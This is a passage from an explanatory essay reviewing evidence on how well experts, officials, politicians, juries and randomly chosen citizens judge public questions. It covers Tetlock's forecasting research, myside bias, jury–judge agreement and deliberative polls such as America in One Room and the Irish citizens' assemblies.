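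Experiments can also assign people to a side about which they have no prior beliefs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes one that assigned participants to teams at random. They were more willing to accept information that favoured their team and less willing to accept information that didn't. Because the teams were random, differences in what their members knew could not explain this.

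In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2025) defends the idea that party loyalty motivates biased thinking. But he thinks that the usual replies to critics of this idea fail, and that the debate needs a better theory of how belonging to a group gives people a motive to believe things.

The objection also leaves open how people formed their prior beliefs. A resident who reads only the newspaper that opposes the toll may respond reasonably to each new report and still be badly wrong, because she chose her newspaper for its opinions. An experiment that corrects for her prior beliefs does not measure the bias in that choice.

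### Cleverness and one's own side

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has studied myside bias, a wider tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of one's existing views or groups. In an experiment he ran with Richard West, some American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car, and about three quarters thought the United States should ban it. Others read that Germany was considering a ban on an equally dangerous American car, the Ford Explorer, and only about half favoured that ban. Students with higher scores on the SAT, the American university admission test, showed as much bias as the rest.

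*On the Failure of Cognitive Ability to Predict Myside and One-Sided Thinking Biases* (Stanovich and West, 2008), which covered more than 1,200 people, also found that people rated arguments more highly when they agreed with the conclusion, and that the more intelligent ones did so about as much as everyone else. This is unusual, since intelligent people tend to do at least somewhat better on many other tests of reasoning.

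Open-mindedness doesn't seem to help either, at least as questionnaires measure it. *Metareasoning* (2025) discusses a puzzle that Stanovich and his colleague Maggie Toplak have described. People who say they take opposing evidence seriously do better on most tests of rational thinking, but show no less myside bias, the fault one would most expect them to avoid. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) found that none of 15 measures of individual differences, including reflection and open-mindedness, reliably predicted people's bias in judging misinformation.

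These studies mostly look at how people treat claims they like or dislike. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) built a test that measures accuracy and bias separately. Participants judge whether statements are true or false, and the correct answer suits the left for some statements and the right for others. For example, the statement that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still increasing every year is false, and people on the right may be happier to call it false. Someone who does equally well on both sets is unbiased, even if he gets half of each wrong. Among 1,359 Germans, bias was distinct from education and political knowledge.

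If bias is about equally common at every level of ability, neither side of the old dispute gains much support. A harder examination would not help Brennan find his cool-headed vulcans. But Cleon's ordinary citizens would be about as biased as clever people, and less skilled at reading the evidence.

There is some evidence that able people are more hostile to political opponents. *Cognitive Ability, But Not Cognitive Reflection Predicts Expressing Greater Political Animosity* (Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues) used 2012 and 2016 national surveys of more than 9,000 Americans. Participants took a ten-word vocabulary test and said how warmly they felt towards more than 20 groups, such as feminists, Christian fundamentalists and liberals. Other people had rated how liberal or conservative each group seemed.

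Liberals with higher vocabulary scores were colder towards conservative groups and warmer towards liberal ones. In 2012, the link between a group's conservatism and liberals' coldness towards it was about three times as strong among high scorers as among low scorers. Conservatives showed a similar but much weaker pattern in 2012 and none in 2016. In another sample of 3,498 people, cognitive reflection was unrelated to animosity.

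Cassario and colleagues suggest that able people are better at recognising which groups are on which political side. Somebody who doesn't know that a group opposes his politics can't dislike it for that reason. The hostility could therefore come from political knowledge rather than from anything unpleasant about clever people, and a short vocabulary test can't separate the two. The hostility still matters for judging collective interests, because a councillor who dislikes the other party's voters may give less weight to their journeys when she decides where to put the bridge, however carefully she has read the traffic figures. The surveys measured only feelings, so they don't show whether people act on them this way.

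### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Researchers can check whether reflection helps people read a table correctly, but questions about which ends to pursue have no answer that everybody accepts. Researchers can still test whether a person's moral judgement changes for a morally irrelevant reason, such as which of two cases she reads first. If reflection improves moral judgement, professional philosophers should resist such influences better than other people.

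The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). Some of their cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Most people accept pulling the switch and reject pushing the man. But people who read about the push first are more likely to condemn pulling the switch too, perhaps because they want to be consistent with their previous answer.

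Philosophers knew these cases well, yet the order of the cases affected them about as much as it affected other academics and people outside universities. It also affected which general principles they accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming somebody as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it. This suggests that some philosophers chose a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given, when they were supposed to judge the cases by their principles. Although they had no party to defend, they used their training much as Kahan's numerate partisans were said to use their numeracy.

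In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a problem made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200. The other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain option. But when the first programme is described as one in which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble, although only the wording has changed.

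The wording swayed philosophers as much as other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effect. Already knowing the problem, having had a settled opinion about it, or claiming expertise on that issue did not reduce it either.

Philosophers do their serious work over months and have colleagues check it for mistakes, so a short questionnaire answered alone may understate how well they reason. People who discuss a case together might also notice a change of wording that each would have missed. Still, policymakers often have to decide quickly from someone else's description, and training in ethics seems to offer little protection against the effects of its wording.

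Reflection also resolves less in the disease problem than in the table. A person can learn what the table shows by doing the division, but noticing that the disease problem's two descriptions are equivalent shows her only that she can't reasonably prefer the certain option under one and the gamble under the other. She still has to decide how much risk to take with 600 lives, which arithmetic alone can't settle. She can ask for both descriptions before she decides, and a government could supply them to everybody.

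## How well do experts and officials judge public questions?

Unlike the participants in most experiments, people who make and analyse policy have colleagues, background reading, and years to learn from their mistakes. If knowledge and practice improve judgement, these professionals should have a good record.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics, and by 2003 he had 82,361 of them (Tschoegl and Armstrong 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*).

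Each question had three possible answers. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by more than 3.25%, or somewhere in between. The expert divided ten points among the answers according to how likely each seemed. Some accounts mention only about 28,000 predictions, probably because they count each question once.

Tetlock scored the forecasts on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination measures whether they give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. Someone who forecasts a 10% chance of recession every year may be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish the years with a recession from the years without one.

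The experts were overconfident. Events they were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. In an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the average expert was slightly more accurate than someone who gave all three answers an equal chance, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that always predicts more of the same. Formal statistical models were the most accurate.

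Experts also did hardly any better in their own fields than outside them. This is the main basis for the claim that informed amateurs forecast as well as experts, but most of these amateurs were specialists in something else. The group closest to the general public, Berkeley undergraduates, forecast far worse than the experts. Berkeley selects able students, so general ability seems to have helped them little without some knowledge of politics. Gardner and Tetlock think that extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. A town about to borrow for a bridge should therefore ask somebody who follows the news whether interest rates will rise, but it may gain little by paying a professor for a forecast.

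Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimpanzees. Tetlock had deliberately left out what he called dumb questions, such as whether a stable democracy will have a coup next year, where knowing something about politics helps most. Offering three ready-made answers also kept the chimpanzees from making absurd guesses. Caplan's objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks experts know nothing, but it doesn't explain why they did worse than a rule a child could apply. Tetlock thinks experts are good at asking questions and sketching options. When British politicians used his book to dismiss experts' warnings about leaving the European Union, he called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

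Forecasting tests only part of what experts need to know about how to achieve a goal, and it doesn't test their judgment about which goals to choose. Tetlock mostly asked experts what would happen, whereas a government needs to know what would happen if it acted differently. An economist who can't predict next year's growth may still be right that a particular tax would reduce it.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

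Experts' style of thinking made more difference to how well they forecast than their qualifications, political ideology or access to classified information, all of which mattered little. Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs and foxes, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing, such as the power of free markets, and apply it everywhere. Foxes know many small things, combine ideas from different sources, and often say "however". The foxes forecast better than random guessing, and sometimes better than the simple rule, while the hedgehogs did worse than both.

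Part of the reason is that foxes were more willing to change their minds. When something surprised them, they revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that the laws of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Suppose an unexpected election result should reduce an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%. A typical fox would lower it to about 62%, and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. Revising a first answer is a form of reflection, and here it did improve accuracy.

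But foxes can also go wrong by imagining too many possibilities. Tetlock asked some experts how likely Canada was to break up, then asked them again after dividing the possible outcomes into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and 2.09 among foxes, because each new scenario seemed plausible to them.

The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehogs had different big ideas, so many of their errors cancelled out.

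The public is also likely to hear from the wrong experts. Tetlock says broadcasters prefer a guest who confidently predicts a coup to one who thinks things will probably stay the same. An expert who wants to be on television therefore has a reason to exaggerate. This is some evidence for Cleon's charge that the Athenians treated political debate as a show, but it concerns the experts whom audiences reward, not clever people in general.

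### Choosing people by their record

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament to find better ways of forecasting. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of events, mostly less than a year away, such as whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill someone. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited volunteers, trained some of them in probability, and put the most accurate, whom they called superforecasters, into special teams.

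Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the ordinary volunteers scored higher on tests of intelligence and knowledge than about 70% of the population, and the superforecasters higher than about 80%. So intelligence helps, but superforecasters are far from geniuses. Commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving one's methods predicted who would become a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence did. An examination like the one Brennan proposes for voters would miss most of what distinguishes good forecasters. Tetlock and Mellers identified their best forecasters by scoring the accuracy of their predictions.

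Some of the Good Judgment Project's success came from how it combined forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, first credited one of the project's results to superforecasters and later changed this to "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method", a formula for combining many people's forecasts. The results of combining ordinary judgements well can therefore be mistaken for exceptional judgement by a few people.

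Tournaments usually grade forecasts with some version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench, a set of questions for testing AI systems against people, provides a recent comparison of superforecasters with the public. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives a score of 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast and 0.145 for the median of a public survey with about 49 answers to each question, where lower is better. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 33 and 38 percentage points, so the public was worse but not hopeless. Using the mean instead of the median worsened the public's score to 0.159 but hardly changed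 the superforecasters', presumably because a few members of the public gave extreme answers.

Superforecasters have no such lead over specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined a contest in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts in 2022 about climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Both underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and the superforecasters underestimated it more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Expecting little change usually works well, but it may have hurt the superforecasters' forecasts about AI, which was changing unusually fast.

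Specialists can have an advantage even in forecasts 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters (lower is better). On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Specialists may have had an advantage only on nuclear weapons because building a bomb takes years of work on reactors or centrifuges, which they know how to look for, while a border can move after a single battle. But the samples were tiny. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. The results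 show that expertise can help with some distant questions, but we can't tell from them how many.

### Officials and politicians in experiments

Most of Tetlock's experts only gave advice. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri tested people closer to the decisions, the staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. They used Kahan's skin cream problem and a political version about minimum wage laws and poverty instead of handguns. About 65% read the skin cream table correctly, but only about 45% did so with the same numbers when they concerned the minimum wage, and the mistakes tended to fit people's political views.

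This directly tests one skill that officials need to judge means, and these officials worked for organisations that promise to use evidence impartially. But they may not judge a real policy so badly, because a report on the minimum wage passes through several people before anyone acts on it. In a further experiment, the researchers found that discussion among staff may reduce some of their biases.

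The staff also made errors that had nothing to do with politics. They were more willing to continue a project if the organisation had already spent a lot on it, even though that money could not be recovered whatever they decided. Like Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers, they chose differently depending on whether the same options were described as gains or losses. Lior Sheffer and colleagues found similar errors among elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018) reports that these politicians were more likely than ordinary citizens to keep funding a failing project and to stick with whichever policy the researchers had described as the status quo. Describing options as gains or losses also strongly affected the politicians' choices.

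These problems test whether people choose consistently, whatever they want. They don't test knowledge of means or the choice of ends. A politician could also have a reason for an apparent error. If he abandons a half-built bridge, he has to explain to voters why they paid for half a bridge, but if he finishes it, few will ask whether it was worth the money. He may be reasoning well about his next election, in which case the fault lies in his aims rather than his ability, and better training in decision-making would not correct it.

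In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined 162 comparisons from experiments run on both elites and the public, and found that scholars tend to exaggerate how differently elites decide. He also examined 43 years of surveys of American opinion on foreign policy. These surveys are more about which goals to pursue, since people's views on sending troops abroad depend partly on what they think the country should care about. Elites and the public did disagree in the surveys, but Kertzer attributes much of the disagreement to demographic differences, such as more elites being men or having degrees, and less of it to elites' special knowledge of foreign affairs.

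If he is right, a foreign minister can't assume that voters would agree with him if they knew what he knows. But the explanation is limited because educated people have usually learned something. A statistician who treats education as part of a group's make-up may therefore set aside some real knowledge too.

Officials can also misjudge the people they serve. For its *World Development Report 2015*, the World Bank asked its staff what poor people in several cities believed. The staff expected about 42% of poor people in Jakarta to think that vaccines could cause sterilisation, but only about 11% did. An official who wanted to help but shared this mistaken view might spend money correcting a belief that few people hold, when the real obstacle was the distance to the clinic.

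### How able are elected politicians?

Politicians might make as many errors as everyone else because they are no more able. Researchers can compare their ability with other people's in Sweden and Finland, where the armed forces have tested most young men.

In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues used the Swedish scores and found that politicians were, on average, more intelligent and had more leadership ability than the people they represented. Politicians also scored higher, on average, than their own brothers, so a privileged upbringing can't fully explain the difference. They came from all social classes in roughly the same proportions as the population. A country can therefore choose able politicians without choosing mainly rich people's children.

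Swedish parties have a great deal of influence over who wins a seat. In Finland, parties nominate candidates, but voters choose among them individually, so the results say more about voters. Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, compared the test scores of men who later stood in local elections with those of other Finnish men. The conscripts had taken the tests at about 18, before any political career. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average for the whole sample:

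| Test | Population | Candidates who lost | Elected councillors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Pattern puzzles | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Wish to lead | −0.01 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Dutifulness | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The average councillor did better at arithmetic than about 63% of Finnish men. This modest advantage is roughly that of people with a university degree or a highly skilled job, and members of the national parliament scored higher. Voters apparently preferred the abler candidates even though they typically had 76 to choose from. About half of voters in 2017 knew their candidate personally, which may have helped them in a way that a survey of political knowledge would not measure. This supports Landa and Pevnick's claim that elections can find able rulers without an examination.

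Finnish councillors differed least from other men on the pattern puzzles. People who did well on similar matrix puzzles tended to make better choices in the tax game of Nunnari and colleagues, so the ability Finnish voters select for may not be the one that helps most with an unfamiliar reform.

Dutifulness concerns aims more than ability. One test question, for example, was whether a man would return the money if a shop gave him too much change. Future politicians scored barely higher than other men on a scale designed to detect flattering answers. Their higher dutifulness is some evidence against the idea that politics attracts mainly dishonest people, at least in Finnish towns, where councillors keep their ordinary jobs and earn little from office. It is weaker evidence of congruence, because a councillor who would always return the extra change may still not notice who loses from the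 bridge. The data also leave out women, but Finland's female politicians have higher incomes and more education than other women, and among men both are associated with higher test scores.

A test at 18 can't show whether someone will judge policies well 20 years later. Jokela and colleagues tested whether abler councillors govern better by looking at elections where a few votes decided which candidate from the same party got the seat. Councils that happened to get members with a stronger wish to lead had healthier finances afterwards. The estimates for intelligence were in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Since the typical council has 27 seats, one unusually able member may not change much. Healthy finances are also only one aim, and a council can balance its budget by closing a library that residents would rather have kept.

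### Able kings

Before modern politics, some rulers had no colleagues who could outvote them. Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer used this fact in *History's Masters* (2025) to study European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. They started with grades that the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods published in 1913 for each monarch's ability and the condition of his or her state. States did better under abler monarchs, but Woods could easily have rated monarchs as able because their reigns went well.

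Ottinger and Voigtländer solved part of this problem by using the royal habit of marrying relatives. Monarchs inherited their thrones whether or not they were fit to rule, and those with closely related parents tended to be less able. Charles II of Spain was about as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. A state's performance during a reign can't have affected how closely related the monarch's parents were, so inbreeding measures ability independently of how the reign turned out. States still did worse under rulers with more closely related parents and were more likely to lose territory.

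This is unusually good evidence that a ruler's ability matters, but it mainly shows that abler monarchs were better at running armies, finances and administration. It is much less clear whether they used this skill to benefit their subjects. When an able king conquers a province, his state grows and a neighbour's shrinks, but the peasants who fight and pay for the war may gain nothing.

A monarch's ability mattered most where little constrained the monarch's power, and it made no measurable difference where a parliament could check that power. A parliament therefore seems to protect a country from a foolish king but also to deprive it of some of the benefit of a brilliant one. This supports part of Plato's argument, since a ruler with complete control needs to know how to govern. But Bagg could accept all of Ottinger and Voigtländer's results and still prefer the parliament, because a ruler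 with that much power is also the most dangerous if his goals differ from the public's.

### When experience teaches

Some professionals judge their own knowledge extremely well. Gardner and Tetlock mention weather forecasters, who make explicit predictions, soon find out whether they were right, and do it again the next day. Professional bridge players are similarly well calibrated. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded more generally that experience produces reliable intuition only if the environment has regular patterns and people get enough practice and feedback to learn them.

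Much routine administration meets these conditions. An engineer who changes the timing of traffic lights can count the cars next week and try again, and a tax office can compare its revenue forecast with its receipts every year. Major reforms rarely meet the conditions. A country may overhaul its pensions once in a generation, and the results take decades to appear, so a person can have a long career in the field and gain little relevant experience. Feedback on the choice of goals is even poorer. Residents can complain that a bridge has ruined their street, but no later event will show that the council gave their sleep too little weight against the drivers' time.

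Even clear feedback doesn't help if nobody wants to learn from it. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl examined 258 large transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than the estimate on which the decision to build was based. Bridges and tunnels cost 34% more on average, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. Anyone can compare a bill with an estimate, so the researchers concluded that the pattern was not honest error and that planners and promoters had deliberately underestimated costs to get their projects approved.

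A town can protect itself against low cost estimates by adding about a third to them, a simple rule of the kind that beat Tetlock's experts. If the engineer says a bridge will cost £10 million, the residents would plan for about £13.4 million. The rule will stop working once engineers learn that towns do this and start lowering their estimates a little further.

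## How well do ordinary citizens judge when given time and evidence?

A town could also ask randomly chosen residents to review the engineer's estimate and question him about it. Courts in several countries already have randomly chosen citizens check a prosecutor's case in this way. Because a professional judge hears the same evidence, jury trials offer the closest thing to a direct comparison between expert and ordinary judgement.

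In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided the cases that juries were deciding in front of them. They published the results for 3,576 criminal trials in *The American Jury* (1966). The table splits the few trials in which the jury couldn't agree evenly between acquittals and convictions:

| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 14% | 3% |
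| Judge would have convicted | 19% | 64% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials. Both convict most defendants, so they would have agreed in about 61% of trials even if each had convicted at its usual rate without listening to the evidence. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient.

*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 serious criminal trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judges wrote down their own verdicts before the jury returned, and agreed with the jury in 75% of trials. In 19% of trials the judge would have convicted where the jury acquitted, and in 6% the reverse. Agreement ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix. Phoenix juries were slightly harsher than judges, though that difference could be due to chance. *Decisionmaking About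 General Damages* reports that in Kalven and Zeisel's personal injury cases, judges and juries agreed 79% of the time, and juries were no more inclined than judges to favour the claimant.

None of this shows who was right. When a judge and a jury disagree, only one of their verdicts matches what the defendant really did. Since they disagreed in 22% of Kalven and Zeisel's trials, their average accuracy can't have been above 89%. It could have been much lower, because the same mistaken eyewitness can convince both. The figures would also be the same if the judges had been right in every disagreement, or if the juries had.

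### How sure is sure enough?

Juries disagree with judges more because they require stronger evidence to convict than because they misunderstand the case. Kalven and Zeisel thought misunderstanding was not the reason, and Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that disagreement depended on how complex the evidence or the law was. When judges rated the evidence at 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted in about half of these cases. At 5, the judges' rate rose to over 90% and the juries' to nearly 80%.

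A judge and a jury can agree on the facts and still reach different verdicts. If both think there is an 85% chance that the defendant is guilty, a judge who requires 80% certainty will convict and a jury that requires 90% will acquit. Legal training doesn't settle which threshold is right, because this is a choice of ends that depends on how many guilty people a community would release to avoid imprisoning an innocent one.

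Juries may also be acting on values that the law leaves out. Kalven and Zeisel suggested that close evidence "liberates" jurors to do so, an idea that *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) re-examines. The agreement rate doesn't show whether a jury that sympathises with a defendant is correcting a harsh law or favouring the defendant for being attractive.

The comparison is only roughly between an expert and an ordinary person, because a jury has up to twelve members who discuss the case, and a judge decides what evidence they may hear and explains the law to them. The judges' verdicts were also hypothetical, so nobody went to prison because of them. But the results make it hard to claim that ordinary people will judge wildly once they have power over somebody, at least when a court makes them hear the evidence first.

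### America in One Room

A jury mostly decides what one person did. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin began developing in the late 1980s, applies a similar idea to public policy. Researchers question a random sample of citizens, let them study and discuss the issues, and then ask the same questions again.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known American example. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the country spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas, and all but three stayed to the end. They received briefing papers with arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They discussed these in groups of about 13 with a moderator, and each group chose questions together for panels of experts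 who disagreed with one another. Nobody had to reach a consensus or vote in public. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions at about the same times but didn't attend.

Democrats and Republicans started out sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals. Some of the largest changes were on these:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
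| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn child a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most, while the control group hardly changed. They moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals, so deliberation doesn't seem to push people towards agreement on every subject. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, by 13 points out of 100 among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

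Althaus and Brennan's statisticians have to estimate what an informed public would think. Fishkin informs some members of the public and asks them what they think, so he doesn't have to assume that uninformed tenants would come to agree with informed ones. His method still doesn't show that the new opinions are better. A Democrat who stopped supporting the bonds because of their cost may have weighed the cost correctly, or may have given a large number too much weight.

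### What was left a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, questioned both groups again after ten months. Participants had largely returned to their earlier positions, and deliberation had no clear remaining effect on their policy views compared with the control group.

If the aim is to advise a government, Fishkin and his co-authors don't think it matters that participants later returned to their earlier views, since the advice comes from people who have just heard the arguments. This is a fair reply if participants forgot what they had learned or heard only one side again at home, but a weaker one if the unusual mood of the weekend had changed their views in the first place. These explanations are hard to separate using the follow-up surveys.

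Other differences did last. Participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than the control group, and more of them knew which party controlled each house of Congress, although that hadn't been a topic in Dallas. Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump in voting intentions was 3.8 percentage points in the control group and 28.2 points among participants. The difference came mainly from people whose views had started out slightly left of centre, and it was larger among those without a degree. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made participants more engaged, and so more likely to vote for the candidate closest to their policy views.

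This is a very large effect for one weekend, and a Republican might reasonably suspect that the event favoured one side. Opinions moved left on four of the five subjects, though they moved right on the economy. The researchers checked for differences in the kinds of people who dropped out of the two groups and found none. Even if their explanation is right, people who vote in line with their policy views are not necessarily voting for better policies.

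For *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Alice Siu surveyed more than 400 young people twice more after a deliberative poll in July 2024.

The most recent state-wide event took place in Philadelphia in June 2025, and 175 Pennsylvanians answered the same 65 questions before and after it (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025), which helped to run the event, 75% were dissatisfied at the start with how American democracy was working, and fewer were at the end. *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, the organisers' announcement, also reports that polarisation fell. But one participant, a 32-year-old from Pittsburgh, told the newspaper that he became less satisfied with democracy after learning more about it and hearing from politicians, and he may have understood it better than those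 who became more satisfied.

In October 2025 the lab turned to a more technical subject, a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, again with control groups. Most people have presumably thought less about such algorithms than about immigration, so this is a harder test of how much they can learn in a short time.

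### Two Irish assemblies

Deliberative polls mostly produce survey results. Ireland has used citizens' assemblies to prepare changes to its constitution, on which the whole electorate then votes.

Abortion was already a crime in Ireland when a constitutional amendment of 1983 gave a fetus a right to life equal to its mother's. After that, parliament could not legalise abortion in most circumstances without another referendum. In 2016, after politicians had avoided the subject for years, the government gave it to an assembly of 99 citizens chaired by a judge, who spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women affected by the law. In April 2017, 87% voted against keeping the amendment as it was, and 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason, most of them with a time limit. Many politicians thought this went further than the public would accept. In May 2018, 66.4%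 of voters backed repealing the amendment, knowing that the government planned to allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

The assembly had judged the public's values better than many politicians had. But opinion polls already showed majority support for some change, so the assembly may have mostly revealed an existing majority. The referendum also can't show that the assembly was right about abortion, since opponents of abortion don't think a majority can settle the question.

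In the second case, an assembly on gender equality recommended in 2021 that two parts of the constitution be changed. One change would extend the protection of family life beyond families based on marriage. The other would replace a passage about women's duties in the home with one obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. But in March 2024, voters rejected the government's amendments on both subjects, by 67.7% to 32.3% on the family and 73.9% to 26.1% on care.

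However, the amendments they voted on differed from what the assembly had proposed. The government's family amendment referred to "durable relationships", a phrase that ministers struggled to define. Its care amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support care, and it covered only care within families. Some disability campaigners opposed it because it seemed to leave care to relatives. Voters might have rejected the assembly's wording too, but it was never put to a vote.

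Agreement with a referendum is an odd test for an assembly. If time and evidence improve people's judgement, an assembly should sometimes disagree with voters who had neither.

### Why the conditions might help

A randomly selected assembly member doesn't have to win votes, please donors or follow a party. This removes the reason for pandering that Maskin and Tirole describe. It also removes the fear of losing office, which, according to Landa and Pevnick, keeps representatives careful. That check matters less when the assembly only makes recommendations.

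Random selection should also raise the group's congruence by bringing its interests roughly into line with the public's. It works less well for small minorities. If 1% of residents would lose their homes to a new bridge, about 37% of randomly drawn groups of 99 would include none of them. An organiser can invite those families to speak, but only if someone knows beforehand who they are.

Members have a better reason to learn than voters do, because one opinion among 13 may change the discussion, while one among millions makes almost no difference. The organisers also set aside time for reading and questions. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people reason more accurately when they expect to justify their conclusions to others. Fishkin and colleagues use this argument to explain why the partisans in Dallas didn't simply defend their side, even though research on motivated reasoning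 might suggest they would.

Talking to opponents can also show people that they have heard only one side of the argument. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek 2026) reports Fishkin's explanation of why the Republicans changed their minds. Many had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes. In the discussions, they learned that these immigrants pay sales taxes and often social security taxes, and that their crime rates are low. Democrats learned how much the bonds for newborn children would cost.

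People may not need a discussion to learn such facts, since Gilens changed opinions by supplying a single one. But in earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Perhaps a single surprising fact is enough to change an opinion that depends on it, while people need to argue about a long briefing paper with somebody before it changes their minds.

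### Who chooses the evidence?

An organiser could steer the result by leaving out an argument or choosing a weak speaker to present it. In Dallas, experts with opposing views and an advisory committee checked the briefing papers, and participants could send questions to neutral fact-checkers. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. This is reassuring about the moderators, but participants can't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. A better test would be to have two organisations with different politics prepare separate events on the same question and compare the results. Opinions moved in both political directions, which makes a crude bias less likely, though each briefing could have had its own slant.

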